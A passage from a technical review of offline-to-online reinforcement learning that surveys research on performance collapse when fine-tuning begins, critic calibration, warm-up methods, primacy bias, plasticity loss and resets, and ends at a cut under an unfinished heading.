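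Sequential tests, such as the one in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), save episodes by stopping as soon as the difference is clear. *Physical AI* mentions a saving of up to 32% for one such test. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) saves more by scoring each attempt in finer detail than success or failure. Such detail can also reveal differences that success rates miss. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), two robot policies succeeded in 13 and 14 of 20 attempts, but failed in different ways and from different starting positions. One can also test a single policy against the log's average return to help choose a fine-tuning method.

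Su, Luo and Zhang (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL*, measured whether such tests are worth the steps they use. Their agents started without a log, in 12 simulated environments with ten runs each and a total budget of 1.5 million steps. An agent first learned online, then trained offline with implicit Q-learning on its own past data or on new data from its best policy so far. During offline training, it periodically ran the current policy for 5 or 20 episodes, and finally kept the version that scored best. Agents that collected new data also tested their earlier online policies to choose which one should collect it. Each round of testing had a budget of 50,000 steps.

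The steps used for tests were taken from learning or data collection, so agents with and without tests both used a million steps before fine-tuning. The tests raised the average score in all 12 environments, whichever data the agent trained on. When the agent trained on its own past data, the score rose from 81 to 112 on the hopper and from 73 to 103 in the large maze, where 100 is the score of ordinary online learning after 1.5 million steps. Some gains, such as 92 to 95 for the ant, were small enough to be due to chance. Doubling the budget for tests added less than 2.5% to the score in most environments.

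Online training after the offline phase mostly didn't help. Fine-tuning with implicit Q-learning lowered the average score in nearly every case. A method that adds a new policy alongside the pre-trained one lowered it everywhere except in three kitchen tasks. A third method, Cal-QL, improved its starting policy more often but did not reach the best final score in any environment. Fine-tuning lasted only 400,000 to 450,000 steps, however. When Su and colleagues allowed a million steps on the hopper, implicit Q-learning did eventually improve on its starting point.

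These tests use far more than a few hundred interactions. One round took over 160 times as many steps as a log of 300 transitions contains, and a single five-episode test of the hopper can take 5,000 steps. With a small log, it is probably still better to test several versions of a policy, if the environment allows it, than to keep the last one by default.

A policy's score before fine-tuning can also be a poor predictor of its score afterwards. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* starts with 16 policies pre-trained on the same log of 100,000 to a million transitions and has a budget of a million online steps. Its method fine-tunes one policy at a time and spends a fifth of the steps on tests. It extrapolates each policy's recent scores linearly and continues with the policy that looks most likely to beat the best score so far.

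On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the best that any candidate could reach, the best pre-trained policy averaged 29 without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning one candidate chosen at random gave 64, and the active method gave 82. Fine-tuning probably looks more useful here than in Su and colleagues' experiments because these policies started much worse. In the medium maze, even the best pre-trained policy did slightly worse than random behaviour, yet the active method reached 99. No strategy in this comparison trained an agent from scratch, so we can't tell how much of the 99 was due to pre-training.

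## Why does performance often drop when online learning begins?

When a pre-trained agent starts learning online, its critic has to estimate values for states and actions that the log did not contain. If those estimates are wrong, a few updates can spoil a good actor. For example, when Su and colleagues fine-tuned a hopper agent for a million steps, its performance dropped sharply at first before rising above its starting level.

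### From logged to self-collected data

During pre-training, every mini-batch comes from the log. If the agent discards the log when it goes online, every mini-batch comes from its own recent behaviour. These new data are narrower than the log in some ways. For example, a maze log may cover every corridor, whereas an agent heading for one goal sees only the corridors on its way. The new data also include states that the log lacks, which the agent reaches by trying random variations on its actions and making small mistakes.

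Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, distinguish unlearning from forgetting. Unlearning is a drop in performance at the start of fine-tuning from which the agent may recover, as it did on the hopper. Forgetting destroys so much of what the agent learned in pre-training that recovery is nearly impossible. They saw forgetting in a task where a simulated robot arm does four kitchen jobs, such as opening a microwave and moving a kettle. They pre-trained agents on a log of about 137,000 transitions, then fine-tuned them without it. The agents trained with conservative Q-learning and those trained with implicit Q-learning fell to almost 0% success and never recovered.

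Recovering from unlearning can take more steps than a small log contains. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 24 runs of a method that also learns a model of the environment. The median run took 12,000 online steps to regain its starting score, 40 times the length of a 300-transition log. All 24 runs recovered within 38,000 steps. The paper suggests keeping the pre-trained policy as a fallback during this period.

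Some unlearning may be unavoidable once the logged data is no longer available. If a task rewards only one precise action, even a tiny change to the policy can lose all the reward. Zhou and colleagues conclude that, without the old data, no method can prevent the drop in every task.

### Overrated actions

Extrapolation error causes the critic to assign far too high a value to some untried actions. Behavioural cloning avoids this problem during pre-training because it doesn't use the critic, but the actor is updated using the critic's values as soon as online learning begins. Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues warn that a few gradient steps can then erase nearly everything the agent gained from cloning.

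Once the agent tries an overrated action, the critic lowers its estimate of that action's value. But each correction takes some bad episodes, and a critic trained on a small log may overrate many actions. The actor also uses the same weights for every state, so an update towards a bad action in one state can change what it does in others.

Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues limit the drop in performance by penalising the actor for the squared distance between its actions and those of the copied policy. They weaken the penalty as training goes on so that the agent can eventually outperform that policy.

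### Underrated actions and the downward spiral

Pessimistic methods such as conservative Q-learning prevent most overrating, but they can make values so low that mediocre actions look good by comparison. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, observed this in a simulated robot arm that picked up and placed objects using camera images. After pre-training with conservative Q-learning, the critic's values were far below the returns the policy earned. When fine-tuning began, the values jumped and performance dropped. Performance recovered as the values reached the right scale.

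If a good action is worth 10 but the critic estimates its value at 1, a new action worth 4 will look like an improvement. The actor switches to it and performance falls, even if the critic's estimate for the new action is accurate.

Zhou and colleagues describe another problem, in which low values spread from unfamiliar states to familiar ones. Suppose an agent moves from state A to B to C, where the right final action earns 10. With γ = 0.9 and no other rewards, the right actions are worth 8.1 in A, 9 in B and 10 in C, and the pre-trained critic has learned these values. It also correctly values a worse action in A at 3.

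Online, a small deviation takes the agent from B to C′, a state much like C but absent from the log. The right action there is also worth 10, but pessimistic training has left its value at 1. The agent happens to try a different action in C′ and earns nothing, so its new data don't contradict the 1. For simplicity, let each update move an estimate all the way to its target:

1. The target for the right action in B is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so its value falls from 9 to 0.9.
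2. The target for the right action in A is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so its value falls from 8.1 to 0.81.
3. The worse action in A, at 3, now has the highest value. The actor switches to it, and the agent stops visiting B and C′, where it could have discovered the mistake.

Zhou and colleagues call this a downward spiral. It gets worse if the agent keeps training with a pessimistic penalty, because the penalty also lowers the value in C′.

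To test the role of the old data, they drew 0%, 5%, 10% or 25% of each mini-batch from the kitchen log. The less old data they used, the more the critic's temporal-difference error grew on the logged transitions, while its error on the new ones stayed small. The critic was fitting the new data at the expense of the old. In the runs without old data, the policy had already lost its ability by the time the values recovered. Li and colleagues also found that when fine-tuning failed, errors on logged data grew and values diverged.

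### Calibrated Q-learning

Nakamoto and colleagues' calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL) stops pessimistic training from pushing values too low. They call a critic calibrated if, in every logged state, its average value for the current policy's actions is at least V^μ(s), the return from following the behaviour policy μ from that state.

Their version of conservative Q-learning adds a penalty proportional to the average over the log of

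Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, a)

where π(s) is an action drawn from the current policy and a is the logged action. Cal-QL changes one term:

max(Q(s, π(s)), V^μ(s)) − Q(s, a).

Suppose a logged episode earned 6 from some state onwards. If the critic values the policy's action at 9, the penalty pushes that value down. Once the value falls below 6, the penalty stops lowering it, because the penalty is applied to the larger of the critic's value and the logged return. A new action that earns 4 will then not look better than the policy's own.

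The method usually estimates V^μ(s) from the rewards recorded in the rest of the logged episode, so it needs complete episodes. On the kitchen tasks, estimating V^μ(s) with a network trained to predict the logged returns worked about as well.

Cal-QL's average score on 11 simulated maze, kitchen and hand or arm tasks rose from 44 to 90 out of 100 during fine-tuning, compared with 42 to 71 for conservative Q-learning and 50 to 69 for implicit Q-learning. The difference was largest on a task in which a robot hand had to turn a pen: conservative Q-learning fell from 55 to 13, while Cal-QL rose from 79 to 99. All three methods kept training on the logged data during fine-tuning.

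Calibration made the most difference with narrow data. Nakamoto and colleagues logged a program that always walked the same route through a medium-sized maze, from a fixed start to a fixed goal. With this log, conservative Q-learning's performance dropped when online learning began and didn't recover, while Cal-QL's didn't drop. With a log that covered the maze broadly, the two methods performed about equally well. A log of a few hundred transitions is usually narrow, so calibration could matter more there, although Nakamoto and colleagues didn't test one that small.

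Calibration doesn't correct overrated actions, and it only protects the policy from falling below the level of the logged behaviour. If a small log contains only one run through some state and that run failed, that level is very low for that state. Calibration also doesn't remove the need for the old data. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Cal-QL on the kitchen task without the log, its performance dropped, then recovered but struggled to rise above its pre-trained level.

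### Warm-Start RL

Zhou and colleagues found that continuing to train on the log prevents the collapse but slows later progress if the training remains pessimistic. On three tasks, Cal-QL with continued training on the log improved much more slowly than RLPD, which had the same log in its buffer but started from random weights.

Their own method, Warm-Start RL, replaces the log with a little fresh data:

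1. Pre-train an actor and a critic with an offline method, usually Cal-QL.
2. Run the frozen actor for 5,000 steps and store the transitions, without updating either network.
3. Discard the log and continue with soft actor-critic, an ordinary online algorithm with no pessimistic penalty, making four critic updates per step.

The frozen actor mostly visits situations like those in the log, where the critic's values are less pessimistic. Updating the critic on these transitions can then correct the scale of its values without starting the downward spiral.

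On seven maze, kitchen and hand tasks, Warm-Start RL learned faster than most other methods that discarded the log, and reached higher scores. It also did at least about as well as methods that kept the log. Performance still dipped after the warm-up, but it recovered much faster than with conservative Q-learning or Cal-QL. Zhou and colleagues then varied the design:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
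| Skip the warm-up | Worse or much more variable results in three environments |
| Warm up for 1,000 steps | Sometimes unstable, or worse in the end |
| Warm up for 20,000 steps | Slower improvement on one kitchen task |
| Warm up with random actions | Little better than no warm-up |
| Use 5,000 logged transitions instead | Similar on hand tasks, slightly worse in the kitchen, much worse in mazes |
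| Keep the whole log as well | No advantage, and slightly slower later on |
| Use Cal-QL for the online phase | Much slower learning |
| Keep the actor frozen for 10,000 or 30,000 steps while the critic trains | Performance still dropped once the actor started learning |

The warm-up data have to resemble what the pre-trained policy does. Warming up with random actions failed, which shows that the warm-up does more than stop the networks from overfitting their first few transitions. Logged transitions worked badly in the mazes, probably because most came from parts of the maze unrelated to the agent's goal.

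Warm-Start RL also depends on successful pre-training. In a task where a robot hand moves an object, the pre-trained policy almost never succeeded, and fine-tuning failed to improve it. On the smallest kitchen log, with under 4,000 transitions, pre-training with Cal-QL reached 15%, and the agent improved only somewhat online. Implicit Q-learning reached 71% on this task before going online, so the small log doesn't fully explain Cal-QL's low score. Zhou and colleagues suggest that ordinary online learning may be a better choice than fine-tuning a poorly pre-trained policy.

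They also tried the method on a real robot arm that had to insert a block with pegs into matching holes. Pre-training on about 17,000 transitions produced a policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. The warm-up then took 11 minutes, and after another 7 minutes and roughly 3,000 steps the robot succeeded in all 20. SERL, which had the same log in its buffer but no pre-training, failed all 20 attempts after 50 minutes and 20,000 steps. Under SERL, the robot often stopped moving in positions that the log did not cover.

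The 18 minutes don't include collecting the log. Zhou and colleagues saved it from an earlier online training run, which had started with 20 expert demonstrations and included human corrections. They report that SERL needs over an hour to learn this task without human help, so 50 minutes was probably too short for it. The experiment shows that pre-training made good use of 17,000 mixed transitions, but SERL might have caught up with more time.

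### A second critic

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, also begin by running the frozen policy, but they use the data to train a new critic. For 25,000 steps, the pre-trained actor collects transitions. The new critic then makes 50,000 updates on both the log and the new data, with an objective that rewards fitting the new data after a gradient step on the old. During fine-tuning, the actor maximises

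(1 − κ) Q_old(s, a) + κ Q_new(s, a)

and on the maze tasks κ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, so control passes gradually from the old critic to the new one. If the old critic values an action at 2 and the new one at 8, the actor's objective for it rises from 2.6 to 7.4. Both critics continue to learn, and the log stays in the buffer.

With 300,000 online steps in total, the second critic raised the average score from 84 to 104 on nine locomotion logs and from 78 to 94 on six maze logs. Nearly half of the locomotion gain came from the walker's random log, where the second critic raised the fine-tuning score from 0 to 88. Gains on the other locomotion logs were smaller.

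Both sources of data mattered. A new critic did worse if it started fine-tuning with random weights or had trained only on the new steps. Collecting more than 25,000 steps brought no further benefit.

Shin and colleagues also added their method to RLPD, which shows how much of the result depends on pre-training. Across the nine locomotion logs, RLPD averaged 96 from random weights, 99 with ordinary pre-training, and 102 with both pre-training and the second critic. Several of these scores varied widely between runs. Pre-training and the second critic together added only six points to this stronger baseline, and the logs were far larger than a few hundred transitions.

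### Holding the actor near its starting policy

Fixing the critic may not be enough. In *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) penalised the critic for moving away from its pre-trained values, which slowed the change in values but didn't prevent the collapse. Longer warm-ups and different update-to-data ratios didn't reliably prevent it either.

Their method, ANCHOR, restrains the actor. It maximises the average of

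Q(s, a) − β · KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the pre-trained policy and the KL divergence measures how much the current policy's choices differ from it. The weight β falls steadily to zero over the first 40,000 to 160,000 steps. If β starts at 1 and reaches zero after 80,000 steps, it is 0.75 after 20,000. Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues had used much the same idea with squared distances between actions.

Cho and colleagues compared the methods without the log on six maze, kitchen and hand tasks, with five runs each. All methods started with 5,000 warm-up steps. The table shows average success rates and the average drop from the starting level.

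| Method | Before fine-tuning | Largest drop in the first 100,000 steps | After 400,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCHOR | 46% | 12 points | 96% |
| Warm-Start RL | 45% | 37 points | 84% |
| Cal-QL | 44% | 34.5 points | 69% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 41% | 38.5 points | 62% |

Warm-Start RL lost about four-fifths of its initial success before improving. On one kitchen task, it started at 73%, dropped 68 points and still ended at 93%. This fits Zhou and colleagues' own explanation that the warm-up prevents forgetting but not unlearning.

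ANCHOR's advantage may be somewhat inflated, because Cho and colleagues chose its best settings separately for each task. When they kept the penalty at full strength throughout, the early drop was small, but the agent sometimes ended up improving less. ANCHOR helped most when the pre-trained policy was good, since a policy that almost never succeeded left little to preserve.

*Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) identifies another cause of collapse in the actor. If cloning continues without the log, the actor is trained to copy its own limited online behaviour. A warm-up of 25,000 transitions kept performance from falling to near zero, but freezing the cloned model worked better.

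### A 5,000-step warm-up with a log of 300 transitions

If the log has only 300 transitions, a 5,000-step warm-up collects nearly 17 times that much new data. A robot that acts ten times a second needs just over eight minutes for this, which is practical. A dialogue system with seven turns per conversation needs about 700 conversations. On an easy task, an agent trained from scratch might learn a good policy within that many steps.

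Whether the warm-up is worthwhile depends mostly on how good the pre-trained policy is. If the policy performs about as well as the person or program it copied, the system works about as usual during the 5,000 steps. Those steps also produce complete episodes from a known policy, which can be used to test it. If the policy performs badly, the agent spends 5,000 steps repeating mistakes it can't yet learn from.

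A shorter warm-up might be enough, but there is little evidence that it would be. The peg-insertion robot's warm-up was about 30% as long as its log. For a 300-transition log, the same proportion would be 90 steps, less than a tenth of a full episode in the larger mazes. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, learning was sometimes unstable even after a 1,000-step warm-up, although shorter tasks may need fewer steps.

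A critic trained on 300 transitions may also have few accurate values for a warm-up to preserve. In that case, the 5,000 new transitions would mainly train the critic properly for the first time. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* examines whether pre-training the critic is necessary. The copied actor may still be worth protecting, and a temporary penalty like ANCHOR's does that without using the log or extra steps. Its effect with such a small log is an inference, since Cho and colleagues used the standard benchmark logs.

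## Can repeated training on early data leave a network unable to learn?

Repeated training on early data left networks unable to learn in at least one extreme test. A simulated robot's networks were updated 100,000 times on its first 100 transitions, and the robot still hadn't recovered after almost a million more transitions. The researchers blamed overfitting. A later team repeated the test on another task and found that the critic's value estimates had grown uncontrollably. Networks can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn from new data, in several other ways.

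### Heavy priming

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) coined the term "primacy bias" for the tendency of deep reinforcement learning agents to overfit their first experiences in a way that harms later learning. In their most extreme test, heavy priming, they used soft actor-critic to train a simulated four-legged robot to run. The algorithm normally makes one update per step, but here the agent collected 100 transitions, made 100,000 updates on them and then went back to normal training. It still performed badly after almost a million new transitions.

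The paper doesn't state a mini-batch size and refers only to the default settings of a public codebase. *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (Palenicek, Vogt and Peters, 2025) builds on the same codebase and lists a mini-batch size of 256 for soft actor-critic. If the priming phase also used 256, it replayed each transition about 256,000 times.

Ordinary training also favours early data, but far less. Suppose an agent collects 10,000 transitions and then makes one update per step, with mini-batches of 256. When the buffer holds n transitions, each update draws a given transition 256/n times on average. Over a million steps, this adds up to about 1,180 draws for each of the first 10,000 transitions and about 180 for a transition collected halfway through. With 32 updates per step, both numbers are 32 times as large.

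The 100,000 updates in the priming test would be a modest amount of offline pre-training. Macaluso and colleagues, for example, made 200,000. Nikishin and colleagues point out that no practical system would train for so long on so little data, but someone who applied Macaluso and colleagues' settings to a log of 100 transitions would make twice as many updates as in the priming test. An offline method would, however, also hold the actor near the logged actions or keep the critic's value estimates pessimistic.

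### Good data and a network that can't use them

A robot that can't run mostly collects examples of stumbling, so bad data might explain the failure. To test this, Nikishin and colleagues trained a soft actor-critic agent on the same robot with nine updates per step, and the agent performed poorly. They then gave its replay buffer to a new agent with the same settings but random weights. The new agent improved rapidly and came close to the best possible performance. The first agent had therefore collected adequate data but hadn't learned from them.

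The buffer came from the agent with nine updates per step, not from the heavily primed agent, whose data may have been worse. The new agent also had a large, varied buffer from its first update, while the failing agent started training with a nearly empty one. The comparison suggests that the same data can help or harm a network depending on when it sees them.

They found a similar failure in DrQ, an agent that learns from images. The agent had to swing up a pole and was rewarded only for success. It made no progress, even though about 2% of the episodes in its buffer reached the goal. Narrow data collection can also hold an agent back, but this buffer already contained rewarding examples.

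### Resets

If the weights are the problem, one can discard them and keep the data. Nikishin and colleagues reset some or all of the network's layers to new random weights at regular intervals and keep the replay buffer. For soft actor-critic, they reset all layers, usually every 200,000 steps. For SPR, an agent that plays Atari games, they reset only the last of five layers, because the earlier ones encode useful information about the images. Performance drops after each reset, but the agent can relearn quickly from its buffer.

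In Atari 100k, an agent has 100,000 steps to learn each of 26 games. Scores are scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. Resets raised SPR's mean score from 0.38 to 0.48 when the best and worst quarters of the runs were left out. The mean over all runs rose more, from 0.58 to 0.91, but over half of that gain came from one game, *Up N Down*.

On the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated movement tasks with a maximum score of 1,000, resets raised soft actor-critic's score from 501 to 656 and DrQ's from 569 to 762. These figures use the best settings for each method. The next table shows how soft actor-critic's score on ten of these tasks depended on the update-to-data ratio.

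| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

Extra updates made the agent worse without resets, but with resets it could use up to 32 updates per step to learn more from the same data. At one update per step, the agent seemed to score lower with resets than without them, although the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap.

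After a reset, an agent relies on its replay buffer to recover what it had learned. When Nikishin and colleagues emptied DrQ's buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch. An agent reset immediately after pre-training on a small log of 300 transitions would have only those 300 to relearn from, so a reset should help more once the buffer also contains plenty of new experience.

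### Runaway values

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated the priming experiment on a simpler task, in which a simulated finger spins an object. They collected 1,000 random transitions and made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on them. With mini-batches of 256, each transition was drawn about 6,400, 12,800 or 25,600 times. The agents could still learn afterwards, but many took longer to start after more priming.

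During priming, the critic's average value estimate for the recorded states and actions started at a reasonable level and then grew enormously. Rewards in this task lie between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.99, so no true return can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The agent had to unlearn the inflated values before it could make progress.

Simple overfitting doesn't explain this result. An overfitted network is accurate on its training data and inaccurate elsewhere, but this critic's value estimates were wrong for transitions it had replayed thousands of times. Hussing and colleagues saw the same problem in ordinary training on a simulated humanoid with 32 updates per step. When the values diverged, the critic's training loss also became very large, so it wasn't matching its own targets.

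They suspect that extrapolation error starts the process by raising the targets for recorded transitions. Adam, the usual optimiser, can then keep pushing the values upward because it sets the size of each step using running averages of recent gradients and their squares.

Results from two changes to the training support this account. When Hussing and colleagues kept the actor close to the recorded actions during priming, the values still diverged, but much less. When they replaced Adam with gradient descent with momentum, the divergence almost disappeared. For the second change, they had to use a smoother activation function than usual, because the actor diverged instead with the standard one.

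Their remedy is to normalise the critic's features, which are the outputs of its last hidden layer. The critic divides the feature vector φ(s, a) by its length before the final layer multiplies it by the weights w:

Q(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) / ‖φ(s, a)‖

Suppose the features are (3, 4) and the final weights are (5, 10). Without normalisation, the value is 15 + 40 = 55. If earlier layers make the features ten times as large, the value rises to 550. With normalisation, the features become (0.6, 0.8) in both cases, so the value is 3 + 8 = 11. The critic can still learn large values, but only by changing the final weights.

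With this change, the agent started learning immediately after 100,000 priming updates, and its values had the right scale. Two common ways of limiting overfitting, weight decay and dropout, reduced the divergence but didn't prevent it. Nikishin and colleagues had also tried 11 strengths of weight decay on the four-legged robot, and none helped.

The two priming experiments aren't directly comparable. Even in their heaviest priming, Hussing and colleagues replayed each transition only a tenth as often as Nikishin and colleagues did, and they used an easier task and ten times as many transitions. Hussing and colleagues' experiment therefore doesn't show that the four-legged robot would eventually have recovered, or that normalised features would have let it learn.

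### Failures that runaway values don't explain

Some of the primed finger agents got stuck even after their value estimates had come down. In these runs, the estimates fell suddenly from very high to very low, and the effective rank of the critic's features collapsed.

The effective rank measures how many independent directions the features use. The singular values of a matrix containing the features of many states and actions measure how much those features vary in each direction. The effective rank is the smallest number of singular values that add up to at least, say, 95% of their total. It is 4 if the singular values are 25, 25, 25 and 25, but 2 if they are 90, 8, 1 and 1. At a very low rank, the critic gives different situations nearly the same features, so it can hardly learn different values for them.

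The rank recovered in some runs but not others as new data came in. Hussing and colleagues suggest that in the worst cases the policy has collapsed too, so the agent rarely encounters anything new. They say this may be why the four-legged robot never recovered, but they didn't repeat that experiment.

The actor can also cause problems. On 15 control tasks, an agent that normalised its critic's features did slightly worse with 32 updates per step than with 8. Resetting only the actor made up much of the difference, and resetting both networks gave the best average score, so normalising the critic's features doesn't provide all the benefits of resets.

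Resets can fail where normalisation works. On tasks with a simulated dog, soft actor-critic with resets did no better than random behaviour, while normalised features gave very good results with just one update per step. A reset presumably can't help an agent that hasn't yet collected useful data.

On the humanoid task, the values diverged at arbitrary points in training, which also doesn't fit the idea of a bias towards first experiences. Hussing and colleagues suspect that divergence depends on how well the data cover the states and actions, rather than on how much experience the agent has. They also found that high update ratios caused almost no trouble on some tasks, while on others the values diverged at one update per step, especially when early rewards were small and uninformative.

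### Dead units, growing weights and collapsing rank

*Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) surveys about 50 remedies for lost plasticity. It reports that the field has moved away from early overfitting as an explanation and towards measurable changes inside the network. Most of the evidence is still correlational, and *AltNet* (2025) likewise describes the precise cause as unknown.

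Dead units are the easiest of these changes to see. In most of these networks, a hidden unit outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. If the input is negative for every state in the data, the unit always outputs zero and gets no gradient, so training no longer changes its weights. Dormant units include both dead units and units that are active but much less so than others in their layer. For example, if four units have average activations of 0, 0.04, 1.96 and 2, the layer's average is 1, and a threshold of 5% of that average counts the first two as dormant.

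Klein and colleagues report that, on Atari games, the share of dormant units grows during training and that this growth accompanies stalled performance. Giving new weights to only those units substantially improved two agents, which suggests that dormant units are part of the problem. They also appear when an agent trains on a fixed log, so they don't require online data collection. But networks with activation functions that leave fewer dormant units still lose plasticity, so these units can't be the whole explanation.

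Another possible cause is growth in the weights. In a layer with batch normalisation, multiplying all the weights by ten leaves the output unchanged but makes the gradient ten times smaller. With plain gradient descent, each update is then a tenth of its former size while the weights are ten times as large, so each update is a hundred times smaller relative to the weights, and the network hardly changes.

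Palenicek and colleagues found that the weights in their critic grew much faster with five updates per step than with one. Keeping the length of the weights in the critic's first two layers constant made training stable, and removing this constraint hurt performance more than any other change they tested. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that weight growth harms training. But weight decay also keeps weights small, and it didn't cure heavy priming, so large weights can't explain every failure.

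The evidence on rank is also mixed. Klein and colleagues cite work linking lower effective rank to larger temporal-difference errors. They also cite a large offline study in which the link depended on the learning rate and activation function. In that study, only a collapse to a very small rank reliably identified poorly performing agents. Low rank and dead units often occur together, but nobody has established which causes the other.

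A method called plasticity injection can test whether a network has lost plasticity without identifying the cause. It freezes the last part of the network, h_old, and replaces its output with

h_old + h_new − h_copy

where h_new has random weights and h_copy is a frozen copy of h_new. The last two terms cancel at first, so the agent's behaviour doesn't change, but it can now learn through h_new. If performance then improves, the old weights were probably holding the agent back.

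A high update-to-data ratio probably worsens these problems rather than causing them. Klein and colleagues point out that agents with ordinary ratios also lose plasticity on some Atari games.

### Warm-starting on part of the data

Early training can do harm even without a critic. Ash and Adams (2020), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained image classifiers on half of a dataset and then on all of it. These networks fitted the full training set about as well as networks that started from random weights, but were less accurate on new images.

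The images had fixed, correct labels, so runaway values can't explain this result. It is closer to the original idea of the primacy bias, and it matters for behavioural cloning, which is also supervised learning. The classifiers could still fit new data but generalised less well, whereas the heavily primed critic was wrong even about its training data.

Ash and Adams's remedy, "shrink and perturb", is a partial reset. Klein and colleagues write it as

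new weight = α × old weight + (1 − α) × random weight.

With α = 0.8, mixing an old weight of 2 with a random weight of 0.1 gives 1.62. A high α keeps more of the earlier training but may restore too little plasticity, while a low α can erase what the network has learned.

Huang, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, looked for similar damage in pre-trained reinforcement learning agents. They trained agents with implicit Q-learning on a standard maze log for 250,000, 500,000, one million or two million updates, with 20 runs each. The agents scored similarly before online learning, but longer pre-training left a smaller share of the actor's hidden units active, and the agents improved less online. Those pre-trained for one or two million updates barely improved.

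The maze log holds around a million transitions. The paper's main text doesn't give the mini-batch size, but at the usual 256, even two million updates would draw each transition only about 500 times. If this estimate is right, then when the total number of updates is large, plasticity can decline at far lower replay counts than in the priming experiments.

Huang and colleagues trained a new network to copy the pre-trained actor, then continued training online with the copy, to separate the effects of the actor's weights from those of its behaviour. All the agents kept their pre-trained critic. The table shows average scores over six logs after 300,000 online steps.

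| Actor at the start of online learning | Average score |
|---|---|
| Pre-trained actor | 60 |
| Random weights | 67 |
| New network trained to copy the pre-trained actor | 74 |
| The same, with half its units frozen during copying | 79 |

The copies started with roughly the same behaviour as the original but improved more, so the old weights were probably part of the problem. Even an actor with random weights did better on average than the pre-trained one, although it did worse on two of the six logs. These were large benchmark logs, and it is unknown whether a few hundred transitions would give the same ranking.

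### Do newer networks still need resets?

The best normalised networks don't seem to need resets in ordinary online training with up to about eight updates per step. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced SimbaV2, which keeps the features and most of the weights at length 1. It also scales the rewards and has the critic predict a distribution of returns instead of one number. Without resets, its average normalised score on 57 control tasks rose from 0.85 with one update per step to 0.89 with two and 0.91 with eight.

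Resets made SimbaV2 slightly worse, because the agent lost time recovering from them. Its predecessor, Simba, has weaker normalisation and still benefited from resets. On the hardest tasks, Simba gained nothing from more than one or two updates per step. When Lee and colleagues removed the new normalisation from SimbaV2 but kept its other changes, it no longer benefited from many updates per step.

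Palenicek and colleagues got a similar result with a much smaller network. Their agent used five updates per step and no resets, and it roughly matched BRO on 25 tasks. BRO is a leading method that uses ten updates per step and periodic resets.

Other recent methods still use resets. *AltNet* adds a second network to avoid the drop in performance after each reset. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) reports that resets alone don't remove the primacy bias, and that resetting more often can make it worse. Its method therefore also reduces the influence of old transitions in the replay buffer. For an agent that starts with a small log, this would gradually phase out the log as new data arrive.

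The tests of SimbaV2 and of Palenicek and colleagues' agent don't cover long training on a tiny, fixed log. By the earlier calculation, an agent making eight updates per step draws an early transition about 9,400 times over a million steps, more than in the lightest priming by Hussing and colleagues. But online training spreads those draws over the whole run and mixes them with a growing supply of other data. During pre-training, all the draws come from the same few hundred transitions, and there is no new data to correct a bad value estimate.

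### How many updates are safe on a small log?

For 300 transitions, about 1,000 updates with mini-batches of 256 is probably a cautious limit. This is an inference, because none of these studies tested so few updates on so small a log. Each transition would be drawn about 850 times, which is less often than early transitions are drawn over a million steps of ordinary online training. The lightest priming that Hussing and colleagues tested used 25 times as many updates and more than seven times as many draws per transition.

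With 7,500 updates, each transition would be drawn as often, on average, as in the lightest priming. With 100,000 updates, each would be drawn about 85,000 times. That is between the heaviest priming on the finger task, which delayed learning, and the priming of the four-legged robot, which didn't recover. No study has located a threshold between these points, and it isn't clear whether the total number of updates or the number of draws per transition matters more.

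The limit also depends on the task and the method. If coverage determines when values diverge, training on 300 transitions could be riskier than training on 1,000, even with the same number of draws. Normalising features and keeping the actor close to the logged actions should both allow more updates. Neither adds information to the data, though, and critics can memorise even 10,000 transitions.

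Monitoring training is therefore safer than relying on a fixed number. If no reward exceeds r_max, and r_max isn't negative, no true value can exceed r_max/(1 − γ). If the critic values logged actions above this limit, it has started to diverge and training should stop. Soft actor-critic adds a bonus for varied actions, so its limit is somewhat higher. Values can be wrong long before they reach the limit, so staying below it doesn't prove the critic is sound. For behavioural cloning, the warning sign is rising error on held-out transitions.

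## How can an early policy keep the agent from finding something better?

An agent learns only about the actions it tries, and pre-training determines which ones it tries first. If the log lacks the best action, a copied policy may never take it and so never learn how good it is. A training objective that penalises departures from the old policy can also keep the agent from adopting a better action, even after the agent has seen it. Both problems can occur even when the network is still able to learn.

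### An action missing from the log

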